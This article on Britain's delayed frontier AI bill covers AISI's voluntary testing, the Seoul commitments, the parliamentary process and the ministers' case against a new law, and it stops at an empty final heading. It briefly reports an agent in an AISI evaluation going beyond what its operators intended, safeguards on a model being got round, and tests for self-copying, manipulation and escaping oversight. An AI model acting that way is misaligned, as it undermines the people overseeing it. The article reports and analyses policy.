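# The United Kingdom's delayed law on the most powerful AI models, and the emergency powers it has without one

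## What was promised, and what exists now

The frontier AI bill is a proposed law that Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 and had not introduced by December 2026. It was meant to place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and to give a legal basis to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests those models. Without it, the United Kingdom has no statute written for such models, and AISI tests them when their developers agree. In an AI emergency, ministers would have to rely on powers that Parliament wrote with other dangers in mind, chiefly those in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the general emergency statute.

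### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and summarising a contract, whereas older AI products did a single job. A model that led the field in 2024 is far behind in 2026, so a law based on a fixed list of models or a fixed level of capability would soon cover the wrong models.

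Few organisations can afford to build the most powerful AI models. At a hearing of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, the chair said the work requires computing power, data, talent and investment, and named the United States and China as the two dominant players. The committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms with headquarters in those two countries develop most of the strongest models. Chinese developers increasingly publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a developer has little control over a model after release. So most of the companies that a British law would bind are foreign, and for some of their models the weeks before release are the last chance to change anything.

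### The AI Security Institute

The last Conservative government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, following an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) called it the first body of its kind in the world. Its job is to find out what the most advanced systems can do and what risks they pose, work with developers to fix weaknesses before release, and give ministers evidence that does not come from the companies.

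In a typical test, a developer gives staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to a model before its public release, and the staff set it tasks. AISI says it examines how much a model can help someone carry out a cyber attack, whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them, and whether it could copy itself, manipulate people or escape oversight. Some of the results become public. Narayan cited AISI's finding, published in May 2026, that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. The testing also carries risks. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent that had deliberately been given internet access for an AISI evaluation went beyond what its operators intended. AISI halted the relevant work and published an investigation.

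The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a government research team. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, lists a staff of about 200, more than 100 of them technical. The institute has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Mark Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, reported that the official reason was to focus on serious risks with security implications, and that a team on criminal misuse was being created. He also reported that critics saw signs that the government was losing interest in safety. The government told Parliament that month that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

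AISI has no statutory footing, meaning that no Act of Parliament lays down its existence, duties and powers. Ministers can therefore abolish it or remove its duties by decision alone. They renamed it without an Act, and in July 2026 the Prime Minister needed none to break up its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, a change that the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* covers in one sentence. AISI is also not a regulator and has no legal power to make companies comply. The committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* that under a voluntary system a company may keep a new model from AISI until after launch, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when official testers disagree with it about a model's safety.

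The government therefore has to negotiate access to models, which an inspectorate with a legal right of entry would not need to do. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October 2026 that the government had spent several weeks in talks with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

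### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Most of what companies have promised is in one short document. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists nine American signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The other seven were Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France. None of the sixteen has its headquarters in Britain. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined by February 2025.

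There are eight numbered promises. The core of them is a procedure that each company undertakes to follow:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches them, and in the extreme case not develop or release the model at all.

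The remaining promises are to keep improving this work, to assign responsibility and resources for it inside the company, to be open with the public about its progress, and to explain what part outsiders play. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its own version of the procedure, before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

Breaking one of these promises has no legal consequence. The document describes them as voluntary and provides no penalty, inspector or complaints procedure. Fortune (2024) noted that the agreement also left the risk thresholds undefined. Each company sets its own and may change them if it publishes its reasons, which makes a breach hard to identify. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle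 to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54% in that assessment, three times the median.

In the Seoul text, the companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and gave as examples independent evaluators, their "home governments" and other bodies those governments think suitable. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI or Google is the United States. So the text contains no promise to let AISI test anything. AISI's access goes back to a separate understanding at Bletchley Park in 2023, when four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Three of the four had yet to provide that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety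 commitments*.

### The wording of the pledge

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election dealt with the subject in half a sentence. The chapter *Kickstart economic growth* promised to ensure the safe development and use of AI through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The other half of the sentence promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The chapter does not mention AISI.

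Two weeks after the election, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme for the coming session of Parliament, softened this promise. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by Deniston, Edwards and Bond of the law firm Bird & Bird, noted that the speech named no AI bill and that the briefing notes did not indicate what one would contain. The best clue it offered was from February 2024, when Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, described a statutory code that would require companies to share test data with the government, give notice of plans to build systems above a certain capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight.

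Ministers made the promise about AISI in the months after the election. Kyle told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that the bill would make the voluntary accords on testing legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run day to day. This would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Later that month the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that the legislation would build on the commitments made at Seoul and Bletchley and would strengthen AISI, "putting it on a statutory footing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). In January 2025, the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025),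 a formal response to an outside review, stated that the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body".

It is unclear how much these plans would have demanded of companies. Kyle told MPs in December 2024 that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing once the voluntary arrangement became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). When asked about mandatory safety testing in the same Lords debate, Vallance replied that the voluntary model was "the correct one". That answer is hard to reconcile with Kyle's plan to make the testing accords binding, and the government never published a draft that would settle the matter.

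### If a company declines a test

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in March, plans to release it in April, and turns down AISI's request to test it first.

If a company refuses to let AISI test a model, AISI can currently ask again, and ministers can call the chief executive, raise the matter in Washington or publicise the refusal. The company can still release the model in Britain without breaking any law on AI testing. It would arguably not break its Seoul commitments either, since those let it choose its outside evaluators.

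An Act that only made the Seoul commitments binding would require the developer to assess its model, publish thresholds and stick to them, and would let some authority penalise it for failing to. The developer could still lawfully refuse to let AISI test the model unless the Act also added a duty to admit testers, along the lines of Kyle's original code.

Putting AISI on a statutory footing might, on its own, make even less difference to this company. Ministers would have to go back to Parliament to close the institute or change its duties under the Act, and its director could publish an unwelcome finding with less risk. Whether AISI could insist on seeing the model would depend on the powers in the Act, and the government did not seem to be planning strong ones. Its reply to a committee of MPs, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, described the purpose as strengthening AISI's "role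 leading voluntary collaboration" with developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper drawing on industry, academia and civil society, argued for this sort of independent, technical body, on the grounds that companies would trust AISI less if it became a regulator. It also warned that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had been less effective because an earlier government never made it independent as intended.

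Only an Act that combined a duty on developers with a power for AISI to enforce access would change the outcome in April. Even then, the right to test a model would not let AISI block its launch. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an exchange in June 2026 in which a member of the House of Lords complained that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before launch and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. That goes much further than access, and neither the manifesto nor the ministers' statements of 2024 offered it.

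### How a bill becomes law

Ministers write the King's Speech, and the monarch reads it at the opening of each session of Parliament, usually once a year. A mention in the speech is a statement of intent, but the legal process starts when the government introduces a bill in either the elected House of Commons or the mostly appointed House of Lords.

Each House takes the bill through the same steps. First reading is a formality. At second reading members debate the principle, and in committee they go through the text clause by clause. Report stage gives the whole House another chance to change the text, and third reading ends the debate. The two Houses then send the bill back and forth until they agree on the wording, and royal assent makes it an Act. By convention the Lords do not vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto promise. That convention would have helped the binding rules on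 developers, but perhaps helped the clauses on AISI less.

Members can propose amendments as a bill goes through Parliament, as long as these fall within the bill's subject, so AI provisions can end up in a law about something else. The current example is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates cyber rules for essential services. It was before the Lords in October 2026, when Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen it against AI risks.

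A bill that is unfinished when the session ends normally lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over into the next one. The cyber bill was carried over, as an exchange in Westminster Brief shows. The government postponed the frontier AI bill before introducing it, so there is nothing to carry over, and the bill would have to begin at first reading.

Much of the detail in British law is set after an Act passes, in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers the Act gives them. Parliament can approve or reject these rules but can hardly ever amend them. A private member's bill on AI, which did not become law, would have had ministers create an entire regulator "by regulations", according to the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024*. The Tony Blair Institute recommended a more limited use of secondary legislation for the frontier AI bill, covering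 technical matters such as capability thresholds and the terms of model access. That seems sensible given how quickly the models change, but it would mean that Parliament voted on the bill before anyone knew which companies it covered or what they had to hand over.

Newspaper reports that "MPs" want an AI law often refer to select committees, which are not part of this process. The government consists of ministers, who decide policy and introduce most of the bills that pass. A Commons select committee consists of backbench MPs from several parties who scrutinise a department. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has eleven members (seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat) and is chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne. It can take evidence in public, and on 13 October 2026 it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI companies,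 then AISI and government officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its report of 18 November identified ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models. But a committee can only recommend, even when most of its members belong to the governing party. The government normally has two months to respond, so its response is due in mid-January 2027.

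## How the bill was postponed, 2024 to 2026

When Labour took office in July 2024, there was some reason to expect an AI bill soon. The law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentioned persistent rumours that the outgoing Conservative government had been working on one. The rumoured bill would have required leading developers to submit their models for a safety assessment, which had been voluntary. There was also talk of changing copyright law to let people opt out of having their work copied by AI developers. The firm thought Labour might be able to move early if a draft existed.

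The King's Speech of 17 July was less definite, and the official briefing notes listed no AI law among the planned bills. Nine days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation", according to *The stakes are too high*, a September 2025 opinion article in PoliticsHome.

### The short bill

Kyle made his most specific promise at the Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024, the day after Americans elected Donald Trump to a second term. He said that the voluntary agreement on testing was "a good code" and was working, and that the bill would make it legally binding. Slashdot reported that he promised to present the bill to MPs in the current parliament, which could last until 2029, but Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that he promised it in the current session, which normally lasts about a year. Both reported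 that he expected Britain to legislate within the next year.

Two weeks later the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that the binding requirements would come "as we move towards the potential of true artificial general intelligence", according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record of debates. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Vallance added that AI had not reached that point. The bill would have applied to companies already selling frontier models.

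The government never published this bill, so accounts of its contents depend on speeches and press reports. The Tony Blair Institute, drawing on media reports from the time, listed only the two aims Kyle had announced, binding commitments and an arm's-length AISI. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* and Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* later reported that the bill would also require developers to hand over large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for AISI to test. Computing said the testing was meant to calm fears that AI could threaten humanity or help malicious users.

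The duty to hand over models may have come from the plan to make existing agreements binding. In November, Kyle praised the testing agreement that companies had made at Bletchley Park in 2023. Making that agreement binding would have created such a duty, but making the Seoul commitments of 2024 binding would not, because they do not oblige anyone to give AISI access. If Kyle meant the Bletchley agreement, the short bill would have covered the developer that refuses AISI access a month before release. But that December he assured MPs that conditions would not become stricter, which suggests something weaker. Without a draft, there is no way to tell what penalty a company would have faced for refusing, or whether it could have released a model that did badly in the tests.

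### The hold-up of early 2025

City AM reported that the bill had been due before Christmas 2024. It had still not appeared on 10 February 2025, when a peer pressed Vallance about it in the Lords. Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent and said ministers were "continuing to refine the proposals", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). He attributed the delay to the need for a law that would keep working as the technology changed.

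Later that month, the press reported a different reason for the delay. City AM, citing three Labour sources, reported that ministers had postponed the bill until at least the summer while they reconsidered their approach in light of the Trump administration's dislike of regulation. Ministers were also reluctant to discourage investment, particularly by American technology companies. Computing wrote that fear of a backlash from Washington had repeatedly delayed the bill.

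The US vice president, JD Vance, showed that dislike publicly at the Paris AI summit in February, when he criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" of AI. The British and US governments then both declined to sign the summit's declaration. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) interpreted the bill's delay as part of the same strategic choice. When a peer asked in April why Britain had not signed, and which words the government had wanted to remove, Vallance offered to write to her with the details.

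In that exchange, on 29 April 2025, Vallance also said the government would launch a consultation "later this year" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A consultation invites public comment on published proposals and usually comes months before a bill. Within six months, the government had gone from promising a law in the coming year to promising a consultation.

Vallance described the scope differently too. He said the law would leave existing uses of AI to existing regulators and address AGI and "the emergence of new, cutting-edge AI", and in another answer he mentioned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that the government was holding the bill back for more advanced systems than people had expected. That could have meant a long wait, since Vallance had told MPs in February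 that some people expected AGI in a year or two and others in a decade or more (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Hersey's reading is perhaps too strong, because "cutting-edge AI" could easily include the models of 2025. But Vallance did not repeat Kyle's plan to turn an existing agreement into law.

### How copyright entered the bill

Developers train AI models on enormous quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. The government had consulted on how the law should treat this use, and it preferred to allow it unless the copyright owner opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly.

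The argument was most intense over a separate bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with the use of data in business and public services. The government had inherited much of it from the Conservatives. Peers repeatedly added a clause that would have made AI developers reveal which copyrighted works they had used. On 22 May 2025 Kyle asked the Commons to reject the latest version of the clause. MPs had already removed a similar one twice.

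Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records an unusually apologetic speech by Kyle, who regretted the timing of the consultation and the impression that he had taken a side before hearing everyone. He said he had believed that an opt-out could bring the sides together, but now accepted that it could not. Labour MPs asked him to at least give himself a reserve power in the data bill, to use if companies refused to disclose what they had copied. He refused, saying that a future minister could use such a power quite differently and that the country needed "a comprehensive set of legislative measures". He said he would set up expert groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards, and propose legislation "as soon as I can". The Conservative MP John Whittingdale predicted that this would take another few years.

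Kyle was speaking about copyright that day, and *UK's AI copyright fight can be resolved with 'comprehensive' law, minister says* (Hersey, 2025) reported his remarks as a promise to settle that dispute. Within weeks, in June 2025, the Guardian reported that the government had postponed the frontier AI bill by at least a year and would replace the short version with a broader one covering both safety and copyright. According to Tech Monitor's summary of the story, the new bill would come in the next session of Parliament, which sources expected to open with a King's Speech in about May 2026. A government source saw the broader bill as a way to settle the copyright dispute. The reason for dropping the short bill was again that the government wanted to stay in line with the US and avoid putting off AI companies.

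The two Houses agreed on the data bill on 11 June, after five weeks of sending it back and forth. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, noted that the final bill left out the peers' transparency clause but required the government to produce an economic impact assessment within nine months of the bill becoming law. That put the next decision on copyright in about March 2026. A law about testing a few companies' models now had to wait for a settlement between AI developers and the creative industries, which ministers had failed to find during those five weeks.

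On 21 July Vallance told the Lords that the government was still preparing its consultation and would update Parliament "in due course". He no longer said the consultation would come that year. "It would be very wrong to try to rush this," he said, because the law had to be right. He now described "a more widespread AI Bill" that would "go across" the economy, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Viscount Colville complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 in March without the safety document he said it had promised at Bletchley, and asked whether this added to the case for putting testing into law. Vallance replied by describing AISI's work with companies.

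### Liz Kendall's period

Liz Kendall succeeded Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. Kanishka Narayan joined the department as AI minister on 7 September, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The PoliticsHome article, published that month, urged Kendall to deliver the bill.

The government stated its position most clearly in the Lords on 17 November, when a minister who was asked about the bill said, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill." The government had previously promised a consultation in 2025, but now undertook only to keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultations". The minister said it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until the government, peers, the creative industries and AI companies had finished their current discussions on copyright. The exchange is in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence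 Legislation* (2025). Another peer warned the minister that if no bill followed in 2026, people would conclude that big technology companies had too much influence over the government.

The copyright talks did not produce a bill. The government published its report on AI and copyright in March 2026. Westminster Brief records that a peer complained the following week that ministers intended to "sit on their hands" and watch how transparency rules worked in other countries. In July a minister conceded that the government's original proposals had not satisfied the creative industries, the technology industry or the Lords, and said that work would continue "over the summer and beyond". The copyright issue, which had held up the frontier AI bill since mid-2025, was therefore still unresolved a year later.

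### The King's Speech of May 2026

The session that was supposed to bring the comprehensive bill opened on 13 May 2026, but the government's programme contained no AI bill. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called such a bill "conspicuously absent", given how often Labour had committed to some form of AI legislation. SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026) found that several other bills touched on AI, cyber security and digital infrastructure, but none was devoted to AI.

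Ministers did include the Regulating for Growth Bill, which is intended to reduce unnecessary regulation. In July a minister told the Lords that this bill would help the country take advantage of AI. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the official guide to the programme, starts with economic security, and its first two entries are a bill to nationalise steelmaking and a bill for a railway in the north of England. A government can introduce a bill that it left out of the speech, but it has to find time for it among those it announced.

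The prime minister, Keir Starmer, was also fighting to keep his job. After several resignations from his government, Freshfields, another law firm, told its clients that the biggest question about the programme was what would happen to him.

### Under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer that summer. He had won the parliamentary seat of Makerfield with the slogan "For Us", which PoliticsHome's *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026) used to argue for regulating technology. In July he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where Kyle, Vallance and Kendall had all been ministers and which was preparing the promised consultation. Anyone who wanted to revive the bill after that would first have had to settle which part of government was responsible for it.

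In the Lords on 16 July, the minister said "we will legislate where we need to". One peer asked whether the new prime minister knew of and supported the policy of leaving most AI to existing regulators, but the minister did not answer that part of his question. Another asked whether an AI bill would help. The minister said the government would look for gaps in the law and "act if we need to", according to Westminster Brief. In 2024 ministers had said that there was such a gap and that the bill would fill it.

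Pressure grew in September, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A government spokesperson was more open to regulation in general, but did not promise a law. The spokesperson said the existing rules might not "always be sufficient" as AI became more capable (Business Quarter, 2026, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*).

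At Labour's autumn conference, Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to put AI "centre stage" in 2027, and would then develop a new global code. Narayan, by now a member of the Cabinet, told an event there that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because he thought conditions in Britain already ruled out building superintelligence in the country. Both remarks appear in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Narayan also wanted the government to find a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism" about AI, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). In October ministers were considering adding AI provisions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would avoid the need to start a new bill.

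Burnham's tone was more urgent on 30 November, when he appeared before a committee of MPs. He read out parts of a letter he had received from AISI the day before. In it, AISI warned that if development continued as it was, AI might improve faster than people could learn to supervise and control it, though AISI said it was highly uncertain. Companies were using AI to build their next models, and this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham then put forward four principles: people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies; and policy should aim to get the most good out of AI while limiting the harm.

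Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne's committee had called for statutory powers twelve days earlier, and he told Burnham that the principles echoed its report. The principle on independent checking is also close to the purpose of the short bill of 2024. But Burnham presented the principles as the start of "a conversation about global guardrails", to take to the G20. Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that testing before release should not become a legal duty, as Constantin (2026) reported in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. Kyle had promised to make testing agreements binding 25 months earlier.

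### Why the bill did not appear

Lack of public support probably did not cause the delay. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which Tech Monitor cited in its report on the June 2025 delay, 88% of people in Britain thought the government should be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks. But these people may not care much about the subject when they vote, in which case ministers could disappoint them without losing many votes.

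The press most often attributed the delay to American pressure, but that explanation rests mainly on unnamed sources, and on fewer of them than the number of articles suggests. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* attributed the claim about February 2025 to anonymous Labour sources who had spoken to the Guardian, and City AM's three Labour sources are probably the same people. The claim about June also came from the Guardian, so the case depends largely on one newspaper's contacts on two occasions. The contacts may well have been right. Their account fits the refusal to sign the Paris declaration, and people in government seldom say on the record that they are shelving a law to please another country. Vallance did not name Washington as the cause in his answers to the Lords in April and July 2025, although in July he said that AI was a global issue to deal with alongside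 the US and the EU.

American pressure seems a good explanation for why the bill stayed on hold in the spring of 2025, but a weaker one for why it was late to begin with. City AM's Christmas deadline passed about a month before Trump took office. Ministers could have begun to hesitate once they knew the US election result, but Kyle made his promise the day after the vote, Vallance repeated it on 21 November, and Kyle was still telling MPs in December what the law would do.

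The evidence that the copyright dispute delayed the bill is much firmer. Kyle set out the problem in the Commons, and the minister said outright in the November 2025 answer that decisions on legislation had to wait for the copyright talks. Kyle also hinted at why ministers could not simply press on with the short bill when he asked how his legislation would "get through either House" if the government had no answer on transparency. Peers had held up a data bill that, as Kyle pointed out, did not mention AI, and a bill about AI developers would have given them a much easier target. Ministers may therefore have concluded that they could not pass a safety bill without settling copyright first, which is a fairly safe inference from Kyle's question.

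But copyright cannot explain the whole delay. The short bill was already late in February 2025, three months before Kyle promised comprehensive legislation. The government could have returned to it in March 2026, when its report left copyright unresolved. It could also have tried to pass the safety bill alone and accepted a fight in the Lords, where the convention on manifesto bills would have given the bill some protection.

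The public evidence on growth policy does little to show why the bill was delayed. In April 2025 Vallance wanted proposals that would "incentivise investment and innovation". In November a peer claimed that the EU's AI Act had cut the number of new AI companies there by 20%, and the minister called this "an extremely good point". The Regulating for Growth Bill reflects the same thinking. Ministers were clearly worried about the cost of regulation, but they had also been worried in 2024, when they were promising the bill. Only the unnamed sources link the concern about investment to a particular decision to delay.

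Changes of minister do not explain the bill's early setbacks, because Kyle was technology secretary and Starmer was prime minister both when it missed its first deadline and when the government dropped the short version. Turnover could explain why nobody revived it later. Kendall inherited a consultation without a date, and ten months after her appointment Burnham broke up the department responsible for it. Officials can carry a policy through a reshuffle if they have a draft and a timetable, but by then they had no public timetable, and it is not clear that they had a finished draft.

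Ministers described each stage of the bill's widening in Parliament. In November 2024 it was to cover a handful of companies. By the following April it was to deal with AGI and superintelligence, in May Kyle promised comprehensive measures on copyright, and in July Vallance spoke of a bill that would go across the economy. Each addition meant more people to consult and more reasons to wait. But the widening was itself partly an effect of the other causes of delay. A government under pressure from Washington, or afraid of defeat in the Lords, had reason to want a bigger and later bill, and Vallance could truthfully say that such a bill needed more time.

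By May 2026 ministers had given up naming a date for the law, and by the autumn they were arguing that it was unnecessary or harmful, which they had not done while they were delaying it. "Postponed" is therefore probably the wrong word from May onwards. Narayan and Reynolds gave their reasons in public, so this last stage can be described without relying on unnamed sources.

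## The case for voluntary testing without a new law

Instead of a frontier AI law, ministers now want AISI to keep testing models by agreement with developers, existing regulators to handle particular uses of AI, and an international agreement to set common rules for developers.

### The ministers' argument

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made this case on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December 2026. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). The most advanced models appear first in the United States and, after a delay, in China, so he said this was "not something any one country could pass a law for". He added that if a legal step meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models", that "would be counterproductive". *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier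 AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes these remarks most fully.

Reynolds accepted that more capable models create security problems. But he argued that Britain needs those same models to deal with the problems, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Constantin reported Reynolds's view that having rules but no one to regulate is as bad as having all the players but no rules.

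Reynolds claimed that a British law would not work and that Britain would lose access to AI models because of it. Both would be true if a developer stopped selling in Britain but kept building the same model for everyone else. Britain would then face the same dangers with weaker defences. That is a serious objection to a law intended to slow AI development. It is a weaker objection to compulsory testing, because developers would have less reason to give up British customers over something that several of them already do.

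Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, puts more weight on defence. When an interviewer asked him in September about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, he replied that the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Two weeks later he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to "look to law alone" (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). He told developers "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", which is only a request without a frontier AI law.

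The day before Reynolds's interview, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, Blaise Metreweli, told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine. Business Quarter also reported that she compared worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's £80 million. The figure in the institute's June job advertisement was lower, at £66 million. Such a requirement for access could come from an international agreement, so Reynolds could agree with her aim and still oppose a British Act.

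### What the argument assumes

Britain's dependence on foreign models is the easiest premise to defend. British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, and few build the underlying models. The government uses advanced AI too. In October Narayan told Parliament that two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of government code, across 18 departments. If Britain lost access to the newest models, its defenders would have to do this work with older ones, while attackers abroad could still use the best available.

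In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly access can disappear when it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in effect barring foreign users from both. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the US Department of Commerce was concerned that users could get round the models' guardrails. About a fortnight later Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and it later lifted the restrictions. The episode supports Reynolds on dependence, but Britain had passed no AI law that could have provoked it.

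Ministers also assume that AISI's expertise depends on cooperation. This is partly right, because a tester needs more than the product that customers buy. AISI ran its recent cyber tests of OpenAI models with the protective filters switched off, and an outsider cannot switch off the filters on a model that runs on the developer's computers. A law could require a company to supply a version without them, but it would be harder to make engineers say where they think a model is weak. Constantin wrote, citing the Guardian, that officials fear a new regulator could lose AISI its early access to American tools. It is unclear whether they expect the companies or the US government to end that access. The difference matters because a company that disliked a regulator might still respond to a fine, whereas the US government would not.

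A third assumption is that existing regulators already cover AI where people use it. Reynolds described British oversight as sector-based, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The financial regulator deals with a bank that uses AI to assess loans, and the medicines regulator deals with AI in a medical device. Each knows its own field, which is a good reason not to put every use of AI under a single new body. But the frontier AI bill was mainly about the models themselves, and no sector regulator is responsible for finding out, before release, whether a general-purpose model can break into a company's network. Lord Vallance's plan of April 2025 allowed for both sector regulation and a frontier law, so the government once thought the two could go together.

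### The plan to lead through the G20

The government's final argument is that international rules should come first. Andy Burnham pledged at the United Nations in September to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The plans include a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and Burnham wants agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification.

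The G20 is a sensible choice if foreign models are the problem, because the United States and China are members. If both adopted the same rules, a developer could not avoid them by leaving the British market. Verification would be essential, as neither government is likely to trust the other's account of what its companies are building. Narayan said in October that Britain would explore how its expertise in hardware could help outsiders check claims about how AI systems are developed and run.

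But the G20 cannot make binding law. Its members agree statements by consensus, so the US government could block or weaken a compact. Butcher noted that President Trump presided over the signing of a self-regulation agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. The US position may be changing. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That requires much less of developers than letting foreign governments verify their safety claims.

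Time may be a bigger difficulty. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, warned in October 2026 that superintelligent AI could emerge within 12 months. If he is right, it could arrive before Britain's presidency ends and well before any compact takes effect. Putting negotiation first is easier to justify if superintelligence is ten years away. Business Quarter reported that Burnham has kept the option of bringing in protections before the talks conclude, and Narayan's promise to legislate where necessary also allows for this. Neither man has said how he would decide when to act.

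### What AISI has done with voluntary access

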